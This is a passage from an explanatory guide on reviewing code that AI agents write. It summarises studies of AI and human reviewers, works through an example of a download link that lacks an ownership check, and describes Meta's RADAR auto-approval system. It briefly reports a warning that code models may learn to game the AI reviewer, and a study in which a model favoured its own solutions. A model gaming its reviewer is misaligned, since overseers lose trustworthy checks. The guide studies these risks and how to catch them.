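Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. Across both halves, the best result rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5 in about five months, and stronger models have come out since.

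The results were worse on another 800 tasks from one large company's private code, where detection fell by up to 25.5%. One reason is that a reader could spot only 23% of those bugs from the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. The shop's `list_orders` problem is of this kind. But this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have been trained on some of the open-source fixes, which can't be true of the private ones.

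Agents also missed more in large diffs and in diffs that mixed several kinds of change. They did worse when reviewing bug fixes, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked what else it broke. Agents were better than human reviewers at finding severe bugs but worse at finding problems that would make the code hard to maintain.

CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms. If Opus 5 makes six comments and one matches the known bug, the other five could be real faults, trivia or mistakes. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) therefore scores reviewers on both the share of known defects they find and the share of their comments that a developer could act on. Both benchmarks start from known bugs because scoring against human review comments would penalize an agent for finding a real fault that the original reviewer missed.

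### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Because one reviewer misses so many defects, a shop might add a second. Suppose the shop's changes contain 100 defects, and each reviewer would find 60 of them working alone. If the second reviewer finds 60% of the 40 that the first missed, it catches 24 more, and both miss 16. If it finds only 20% of those 40, it catches 8 more, and both miss 32.

In general, the share of defects that escapes is

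**(1 − a) × (1 − b)**

where *a* is the share that the first reviewer catches, and *b* is the share that the second catches *of what the first missed*. It is tempting to use the second reviewer's overall success rate for *b*, but that is right only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. Usually *b* is lower. Some defects are hard for everyone, and two reviewers may also share training, a conversation or a misleading description.

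A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better addition. If the second reviewer found only 40% of defects, but its misses were independent of the first reviewer's, 24 of the 100 defects would remain, compared with 32 for the stronger but more similar reviewer.

The CRBugBench results give *b* for a person followed by an agent. The benchmark was built so that people had caught 50% of the bugs. Opus 5 caught 71.9% of all the bugs, but 64.2% of those that people had missed, so 0.5 × 0.358, or 17.9%, escaped both. If the misses had been independent, about 14% would have escaped both. The overlap is therefore fairly small, and the combination is clearly better than either alone.

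This calculation combines reviews that took place separately, and people may review differently when they already have a list of findings. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews drew expert developers' attention to the issues listed in the reviews. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional severe ones, and saved no time.

### Reviewing one's own work

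The easiest way to make a reviewer more independent is to start a new session. An executor that misread the sentence about refunds may report no problem with its code when asked about it in the same conversation. A new session at least reads the sentence again, and a different model may also have different tendencies.

Having a model review its own work in a new session has shown a small measured benefit so far. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 28.6% when reviewing in a new session and 27.1% in the original one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the records for these same-model reviews were incomplete.

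Adding a review by a different model seemed to help more than adding a second review by the same one. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. Opus did best on the code alone.

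*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of two models on 116 competitive programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to submit a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Programs repaired | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
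| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work by reviewing it but made Opus's work worse, so using a different model as the reviewer isn't automatically an improvement. In one case, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. The experiment required reviewers to submit a program, which probably encouraged rewrites, and a normal workflow would rerun the tests and catch some of the errors. Still, these results are a good reason to have reviewers report problems and leave the editing to the executor.

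Yang and colleagues also tested panels, in which one agent merges the findings of several others. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the panels' costs averaged over both halves of the benchmark:

| Arrangement | Bugs found | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| One review with a request for more findings | 62.7% | $1.59 |
| A second agent improves the first review | 59.6% | $3.62 |
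| Three reviews by the same model | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by the same model | 62.0% | $9.77 |

The panel of different models did no better than three copies of one model, and a better instruction beat both at a quarter of the price. The merging agent may have dropped findings that only one reviewer made, which are the ones a mixed panel should add. A team that pays for a second model should therefore keep that model's findings separate, at least until someone has checked how many are new.

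A model may also be too lenient with its own code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time with authorship hidden. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63% and 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution had a docstring (a short description inside the function), Claude chose that one 84% of the time. Once the researchers had standardized the style, no model significantly favoured its own code. Switching to another model therefore won't necessarily help if that model also prefers documented code.

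Together, these results favour a strong reviewer in a fresh session. A different model is worth adding if it is about as good as the first, but a weak one adds little just by being different.

### Sending findings back to the executor

After the reviewer reports its findings, the executor can fix the faults, rerun the tests and submit the new diff for another review. The reviewer then has to check that the old faults are gone and that the fixes haven't caused new ones. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tests models on both checks over several rounds. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 reported too little and missed many defects, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were more balanced.

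The executor also needs permission to disagree. In the shop, a reviewer might notice that the export lists cancelled orders and the "My orders" page doesn't, and recommend removing them for consistency. This sounds sensible and would break the export, since the specification requires those orders. The executor should reject the finding, quote the line from the specification and leave the disagreement where a person will see it:

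```text
1. Any administrator can export.         Fixed; test added.
2. Export lists cancelled orders.        Rejected: required by spec.md.
3. Link may expire early in some zones.  Open: needs a decision.
```

The loop needs a limit, as the test loop did. It is also sensible to start a new session for each round. Song reports that in his own earlier experiment, a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms and found no more of the errors.

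### Which comments developers act on

On real projects, developers don't adopt most of what reviewer agents suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. When comments included replacement code that could be accepted directly, developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from agents and 56.5% of those from people. Agents made so many more suggestions that developers adopted about the same number from each group, roughly 14,500, but they did not adopt another 73,000 from agents.

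*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. In its sample of 54,713 agent comments on Python projects, developers resolved 72.9% of the discussions that Copilot started, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But "resolved" means only that someone marked the discussion as finished, possibly without changing anything. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code had moved closer to it.

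Adoption, in turn, is too strict as a measure of usefulness. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted:

| Developer's response | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would break the code | 28.7% |
| They fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| It was unnecessary, or the code already handled it | 16.4% |
| They said they had fixed it, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
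| They preferred a different style or implementation | 10.2% |

The quarter of developers who fixed the problem another way still learned something from the comment. However, more than a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and a developer in a hurry could have accepted them with one click.

Missing project knowledge is the other common problem. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied. In 112, the code was deliberate, for reasons the agent had no access to or missed. In 67, the agent's suggestion was incorrect. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. Developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments, so it is unknown why the rest were left unresolved.

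Some of this is avoidable. If someone notes in the shop's instruction file that "My orders" hides cancelled orders on purpose, the agent won't need to raise this in every review. Including ready-made code in comments also helps, since developers acted on 75.5% of comments that had it and 64.6% of those that didn't.

People also use review differently from agents. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, more than 95% of the agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Such a question can reveal that nobody decided to remove it. Fewer of people's comments shared knowledge of the project, but authors adopted 75.8% of the code suggested in them.

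### How common AI review of AI code is

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents on public GitHub projects, mostly from 2025 and early 2026. An AI reviewer had examined 8.8% of them. In most of these cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Only 1.6% of all the pull requests had a review from a different product. These figures don't show how often a model reviewed its own work, because one product can run several models and different products can run the same model.

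The products showed no clear sign of reviewing their own work more leniently. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own work than on others', although the changes may have differed in size and difficulty.

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, conducted the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. People are usually still involved, since 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, and 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Anthropic's reviewer likewise leaves approval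 to people, although Meta now approves some changes automatically.

A person who checks the agent's flags can remove false alarms, but this check doesn't catch faults the agent never flagged. In a separate Microsoft survey, 54% of respondents said AI comments miss important issues at least half the time. Using AI review wasn't linked to less difficulty keeping up.

OpenAI's reviewer and code generator are part of the same Codex model, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews are positive. But Trębacz warns that developers may rely too much on the reviewer and that models may learn to game it. Positive reactions wouldn't reveal either problem. Counting escaped defects would be more informative, but only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organizations track them, compared with 30% for token use.

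## How a person reads a diff written by a model

By the time a pull request reaches a person, the tests have usually passed and a reviewer agent has commented. The person still has to decide whether to merge code that nobody on the team wrote. It is better to start with the purpose of the change and read line by line only where a mistake would do the most harm, because reading from top to bottom gives the most attention to whichever file comes first.

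### A commit that passes its tests

This is the shop executor's commit for step 3 of the export plan, which lets a customer download the finished file from an emailed link:

```diff
 exports/routes.py
+def link_expired(link):
+    return now() - link.created > timedelta(hours=24)
+
+@app.get("/exports/<id>")
+@login_required
+def download_export(id):
+    link = ExportLink.get(id)
+    if link_expired(link):
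+        return error("This link has expired.")
+    log.info(f"{current_user.email} downloaded {link.file}")
+    return send_file(link.file)

 tests/test_export.py
+def test_owner_can_download():
+    assert get(link, user=owner).ok
+
+def test_link_requires_login():
+    assert not get(link, user=None).ok
+
+def test_link_stops_working():
+    assert not get(link, user=owner, hours_later=25).ok
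```

The line `@login_required` blocks anyone who hasn't logged in. All three tests pass, but the commit has a serious fault and repeats code the shop already has.

Before opening the code, the reviewer should be able to state its purpose in a sentence, such as "An account's owner can download the account's records from an emailed link for 24 hours." The pull request's description may not state the purpose. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that reads "Added a 5-second timeout to the external API call", when the purpose was to keep the program from hanging if the other service didn't respond. If the specification doesn't give the purpose either, the reviewer should ask for it before reading further.

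The reviewer next compares the diff with the approved plan. Step 3 of the plan specified a link that requires a login and expires after 24 hours, and the commit meets both requirements. The reviewer finds nothing wrong in this comparison, because the plan has the same gap as the code.

Then the reviewer looks for changes nobody asked for. Some of these are welcome, such as adding a missing check for an empty value. Here the executor added a line that writes the customer's email address to the shop's log at every download. That might help the shop trace a leak, but somebody has to decide whether the log may hold those addresses.

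New code may also do a job that existing code already does. The reviewer can search the project for a likely word, such as "link", or have an agent search for similar functions. In the shop, this turns up a function that protects the links to invoices:

```python
def link_is_valid(link, user):
    return (link.account.owner == user
            and now() - link.created <= timedelta(hours=24))
```

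The new `link_expired` duplicates the second half of this function. If the shop later shortens its links to 12 hours, someone will have to remember to change both copies. More importantly, the function's first half checks that the user owns the account, and the new code does not.

A reviewer who missed the duplicate could still find the fault by asking which wrong program would pass the tests. The tests cover the owner and a visitor who hasn't logged in, but not a customer logged in to a different account, so a program that lets every customer download every file would pass.

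Whatever the tests cover, the reviewer should read line by line any code that handles permissions, money, personal data or deletion, and anything else that is hard to undo. For example, `download_export` checks whether the user is logged in but not whether they own the export. The links are numbered, so a customer who receives `/exports/1041` could try `/exports/1042` and download another company's orders. The executor had applied the owner rule where customers request an export, as step 2 required, but not where they download it.

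People have a particular reason to read permission rules themselves. At Meta, Maddila and colleagues found that security accounted for 19.1% of the human comments that led to code changes, but only 2.0% of the comments from the company's AI reviewer.

The reviewer can then sample the rest. Sampling is good at finding mistakes that the executor repeated, but it will probably miss a mistake made only once. If a diff makes the same edit in 400 files and the reviewer opens 30 at random, the chance of seeing at least one wrong file is about 80% when 20 are wrong, but 7.5% when only one is. If anything in the sample is unexpected, the reviewer has reason to read everything.

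That leaves four possible decisions:

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Merge | The reviewer can explain the change and has found nothing that needs fixing |
| Return | The approach is right, and the reviewer can name what is wrong |
| Split | The diff contains several independent changes, or is too large to read carefully |
| Discard | The approach is wrong, so a corrected plan and a new run will be quicker than repairs |

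The shop should return this commit. The executor should replace `link_expired` with `link_is_valid`, add a test with a customer from another account, and remove the log line unless the shop wants it. Somebody should also correct step 3 of the plan, or the next executor to use it may make the same mistake.

### How much code a person can read carefully

The best-known limits on review size and speed come from a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which Jason Cohen of the software company SmartBear described in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when changes were large or when they read quickly. Cohen recommended reading at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at under 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. At 300 lines an hour, the shop's whole 204-line export would take about 40 minutes to review, and a 2,000-line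 diff would take nearly seven hours.

These limits are rough. The Cisco study counted the defects that reviewers reported, so it didn't measure how many they missed. Large changes may also contain more routine code, with fewer defects to find, and SmartBear sold a review tool. But a team can still reasonably use the limits to decide when to ask for a smaller diff.

The order of the files matters too. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues planted two defects in different files and had 106 people review the change. File position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. Review tools usually sort files alphabetically, so a reviewer should open the riskiest file first.

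Meta has tried to automate some of this with a tool called ARCTIC. It infers the purpose of a change from the developer's conversation with the agent, scores how far the diff departs from that purpose, and picks a few regions for a person to read first. Engineers approved 101 of the 112 statements of purpose they rated. The tool's scores fell into the same one of five categories as human judgments 64% of the time, and most misses were off by only one category.

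The highlighted regions were much less reliable. Maddila and colleagues report that, in 208 diffs where human reviewers had found real problems, the top five regions included a real defect only about 10% of the time. The figure for Meta's earlier AI reviewer was 3%. A reviewer can start with the highlighted regions but should also read the rest of the diff.

Meta also let some authors land changes after reviewing their own work with ARCTIC, without a colleague's review first. Nobody has attributed a defect to these changes, but engineers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Both rates are low, and reverts are a rough measure. Still, ARCTIC was supposed to select changes with few warning signs, so a revert rate nearly twice as high makes the lack of attributed defects less reassuring.

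### Reading after a model has commented

A list of AI findings can make a reviewer search less widely. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this *anchoring* with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to wrong logic, in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Some reviewers started with no review, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

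| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the people who received them added very little. The extra problems these people reported were mostly minor, as Yang and colleagues noted when citing this study. Reviewers who worked alone commented on a wider range of lines, while those with an AI review mostly commented near the lines it had marked. Even the complete review saved no time, because people still had to check each comment against the code.

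In the experiment, the odds of finding a planted problem in a text-handling program of more than 400 lines were about an eighth of the odds in the smallest program, after adjusting for the type of problem and the reviewer's experience. The programs also did different things, so length may not fully explain the difference.

GPT-4 is far behind today's reviewer agents, and people wrote the original programs. A better agent leaves fewer faults for the person to find, but a person who reads only where the agent has commented is unlikely to find the rest. Anchoring on the agent's comments lowers the share of its missed faults that the person catches. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own comments. The shop's reviewer can do this without a special tool by reading the risky code first, then opening the agent's findings before deciding.

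AI-proposed fixes can also give reviewers more to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024 in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI patches for their own comments, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. Showing the patches only to authors and collapsing them for reviewers removed the delay.

Simply knowing that a model wrote the code may have less effect. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as the work of an invented AI tool. Reviewers scrutinized the labelled code as closely as the rest but took longer over it.

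None of these experiments measured how many faults people find in code written by a current model. That code may be harder to judge, because a model can write a wrong permission rule as neatly as a right one. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still called for controlled studies of automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily) and fatigue among people who review such code. Until then, a team can measure its own detection rate by occasionally planting a known fault in a diff and recording whether the reviewer finds it, as long as someone is responsible for removing the fault before the merge.

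### What reviewers at Microsoft report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how code review has changed. The researchers interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads, then surveyed 2,590 people in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people they emailed gave usable answers. They identify the site only as "our company", but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there.

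Among respondents, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools had removed the small faults, while others had too much code to review in detail. More than half of respondents (56%) agreed that they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

The table shows how many respondents met each problem in at least half of cases, and how they compared its frequency with the time before AI-assisted coding:

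| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Their review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The code repeated something that already existed | 27% | 39% | 26% |
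| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The increase in repeated code was only a weak statistical trend. Descriptions had improved, perhaps because agents always write one. But interviewees complained that these descriptions often left out the author's reason for the change.

Subtly wrong code is hard to catch because it usually comes with signs that it works. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. Another interviewee asked authors why they hadn't done something differently and was told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely. One reviewer now gives every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how closely the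 author has looked at it.

Code review also left 56% of respondents more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. Some 53% had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Many respondents also found review less useful for mentoring, which may affect how well teams understand their code over time.

Of those asked, 78% thought AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. But people who used it were slightly more likely to have difficulty keeping up. Newman and colleagues think people adopt the tools because they have a heavy load, not that the tools cause it. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review hadn't been good enough.

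The survey also asked which strategies had helped. Respondents marked the ones they had used or seen, then chose up to two as the most helpful. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Rough share of users who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
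| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Authors finish a change before requesting review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| The team holds training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |

Self-review was chosen most often overall, partly because many people had tried it. Among people who had used each strategy, a larger share chose context about intent than self-review, and training had the largest share. The last column is biased in a different way, because someone who had used only two strategies could choose both.

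These are opinions about what helped. Nobody measured whether teams that required self-review merged fewer faults or spent less time reviewing, and the researchers say that reports of helpfulness don't demonstrate effectiveness. Self-review is still worth trying first, because it takes little effort and gives the work to the person who made the request. In the shop, whoever ran the executor should read the download code and be able to explain who can use the link before asking a colleague to review the code.

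The interviewees, mostly senior people with unusually heavy loads, described worse behaviour from authors than the survey respondents did. For example, interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, but more respondents said this had become rarer (32%) than more common (24%).

### Why maintainers merge or reject agents' pull requests

Most of the evidence from public projects comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub, mainly in 2025. Several research teams have used it, so their results are not fully independent. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 of these pull requests, from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Maintainers merged 71.5% and closed 21.6% without merging. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex and 43.0% for Copilot, but the agents worked in different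 projects, so this isn't a fair comparison of their code.

When maintainers close a pull request, the code is often not the reason. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected ones by hand. Only 35.7% had clearly failed on technical grounds, while 31.2% had run into duplicates, inactivity or other workflow problems, and 33.1% showed no visible reason. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found a similar pattern in 326 unmerged bug fixes:

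| Reason for closing | Share |
|---|---|
| Another pull request had solved the problem | 22.1% |
| Tests failed | 18.1% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 15.3% |
| Nobody had worked on it for too long | 9.2% |
| The problem no longer mattered | 8.0% |
| Reviewers started but didn't finish | 5.5% |
| It failed to build or deploy | 5.2% |
| Maintainers rejected it after revisions | 4.9% |
| Nobody reviewed it | 4.6% |
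| Maintainers gave no explanation | 4.0% |
| Other | 3.1% |

Technical failures account for about 39% of these closures. The most common reason is that somebody else had already fixed the bug, which a person could have checked before starting the agent.

Design disagreements are another reason to settle questions early. Nachuma and Zibran read 30 unmerged pull requests and found that 10 had failed because of disagreements about design, more than for any other reason. In the full dataset, pull requests were less likely to be merged if they were larger or if their authors rewrote the branch's history during review, which makes it hard for a reviewer to see what has changed since the last review. Extra commits and tests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. Pull requests that received at least one review were much more likely to be merged, though maintainers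 may have chosen to review the promising ones.

Public records show less about how carefully people read what they merged. Of 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79.1% showed no revision in response to feedback and no repairs by the reviewer. These merges are as hard to interpret as silent approvals. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) examined about 110,000 pull requests from mid-2025 and found that projects later changed agents' code more than human code. That could mean reviewers had missed problems, but the agents' code and the human code also came from different kinds of project.

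Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared pull requests within the same projects and found visible human participation in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. The content of the comments differed, however. On agents' work, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's work. Such an instruction doesn't show whether the person read the code closely. When people did discuss the code, Zhong and colleagues found 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written changes than on human-written ones.

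Clear presentation may save some of that effort. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded sooner to agents' pull requests with well-structured descriptions, though projects that expect such descriptions may also be better organized.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

People who review agents' work repeatedly seem to approve more of it and comment less. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, and approvals of human work in the same projects fell over the period.

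Reviewers may have left fewer comments because of *habituation*, in which people check less after many uneventful approvals. The code may also have needed fewer comments, since the agents improved during 2025. The researchers did not measure code quality, so they could not rule this out. The typical wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so some reviewers may just have had longer queues.

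By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. The two results can both be true, because more changes may now get a human review while experienced reviewers put less effort into each one. Human review is also not always independent. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, only the person who had started the agent examined the work, compared with 21.5% for human pull requests.

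It is still unclear whether lighter review lets more defects through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output, and where many approvals were silent. It found that developers submitted bug fixes more often after AI-written changes, but their submissions of new features rose by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general. The data didn't show which change had made each fix necessary.

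Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person check some of the changes when one reviewer has approved a long run without objection, but they haven't tested either idea. A second check would at least help a team judge whether the reviewer had good reason to comment less. If the second person finds no problems in the approved changes, the reviewer probably did have good reason.

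## Deciding which changes a person must review

People who are asked to read every change may approve many of them without reading carefully. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that sending everything to a person invites "consent fatigue", and recommends human review only where a decision needs judgment. But it is difficult to identify the changes that need judgment when no one has read them yet.

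### What makes a change risky

A team can usually judge the risk from the changed files, the purpose of the change and the history of whatever produced it. These are some changes the shop might make:

| Change | Possible damage | Easy to undo? | New kind of change? | Sensitive code? | Record of the source | Person needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling on the help page | Slight | Yes | No | No | Hundreds of clean merges | No |
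| Delete unused functions with a tested script | A page breaks | Yes | No | No | Dozens of clean merges | No, if the tests pass |
| Ship free from exactly 50 euros | Wrong charges | Partly, with refunds | No | Money | Mixed | Yes |
| Let customers download their export | Leaked records | No | Yes | Permissions | None | Yes |
| Add a command that runs at every installation | Stolen passwords | No | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |

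One bad answer can be enough to require human review. The shipping fix is a familiar kind of change and only one character long, but it affects what customers pay. The export is worse because reverting the code doesn't retrieve records that someone has already downloaded. One reviewer surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* would require every AI-generated database change to include a note on how to roll it back.

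Sensitive code includes files that customers never see. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists build scripts, CI configuration and the instruction files that agents read. Build scripts and CI configuration run automatically, often with access to passwords, and a bad line in an instruction file affects every later session. Agents often edit these files while doing another task, and a reviewer focused on the requested change can miss the edit. The decision about which changes a person must review therefore has to be based on the files in the diff rather than the change's description.

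### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Meta now merges some changes that no person has reviewed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Meta built because diffs were arriving faster than people could review them. A diff normally has to pass several layers of checks, and if it fails any of them, it goes to a person.

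The first layer is eligibility, which depends on who or what wrote the diff. Some diffs come from *codemods*, programs that make the same kind of edit throughout the code. Engineers can approve a codemod once if it doesn't use a language model, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the model review. If a model writes the edits, each diff needs its own check.

The rules are most detailed for *runbooks*, which are prewritten prompts for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) for 60 days. It also needs few reverts, few human rejections and enough merged diffs for its record to be meaningful. Each runbook has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or work on sensitive areas.

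RADAR then applies fixed rules. It excludes open-source code, code covered by SOX (a US law on financial reporting) and any diff that requires an additional review. For diffs written by people, it also rejects certain files and phrases.

The third layer is a risk score from a machine-learning model, which predicts how likely a diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. The threshold depends on the source:

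| Source of the diff | Diffs that can pass |
|---|---|
| Codemod without a language model, approved in advance | All, with no score needed |
| Runbook with a strong safety record | The safest 50% |
| Other runbooks and AI bots | The safest 20% |
| A person | The safest 5%, by default |

People face the strictest limit because a person's next diff could be about anything, while a runbook repeats one familiar job. Meta organizations can also choose their own thresholds, and one organization effectively skips the score for bots and relies on the model review.

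In that review, an agent reads the diff and looks for signs that it is safe or risky. Safe changes include formatting, extra tests, removing unused code and *refactoring*, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. Warning signs include suspected bugs, security holes and large structural changes. The agent accepts a diff only if every change in it is safe and the confidence score is at least 8 out of 10.

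Automatic validation, such as CI, must also succeed. An approved bot diff then waits for a set time before it merges, so a person can still reject it. Like the timer that approves plans in Jules, this delay helps only if somebody looks before it ends. Human authors can merge their diff immediately once RADAR has verified it, and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the diff also passes a stricter check, it needs no human review.

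The shop's download code should fail the model review because it controls access to customers' records. But the reviewer agent might see the login requirement and overlook the missing owner check, as the executor did. A fixed rule requiring a person to review every change in `exports/` would apply even if the agent missed the problem.

### RADAR's safety and speed

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other diffs.

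RADAR selects low-risk changes, so those ratios don't show that it reviews code better than people do. Suppose 5,000 of a company's diffs are simple cleanups, one of which is harmful, and another 5,000 are ordinary changes, 50 of which are harmful. An automatic reviewer that approved all the cleanups without reading them would catch nothing, but its incident rate would still be one fiftieth of the rate for the ordinary changes.

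A fair test would send a random half of the diffs that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. It would need a great many diffs, since incidents among such changes are rare. Meta didn't do this, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of random assignment could have influenced the results. According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and seem to have concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have detected any of them. This evidence is more direct, but the footnote's wording is ambiguous, and the experts would have been judging in hindsight.

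The figures also cover every diff that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't merge. People will have reviewed many of those, so the low rates don't apply only to changes that nobody read.

Low incident rates still suggest that Meta can find a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, which it needs to do to save its reviewers' time. But such selection isn't guaranteed to work. When Meta let some authors merge their own changes with the help of ARCTIC, engineers reverted those changes about twice as often as ordinary ones.

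Meta later relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues report that safety remained stable, but they give only one set of rates for the whole rollout, so it is hard to tell what effect the looser threshold had.

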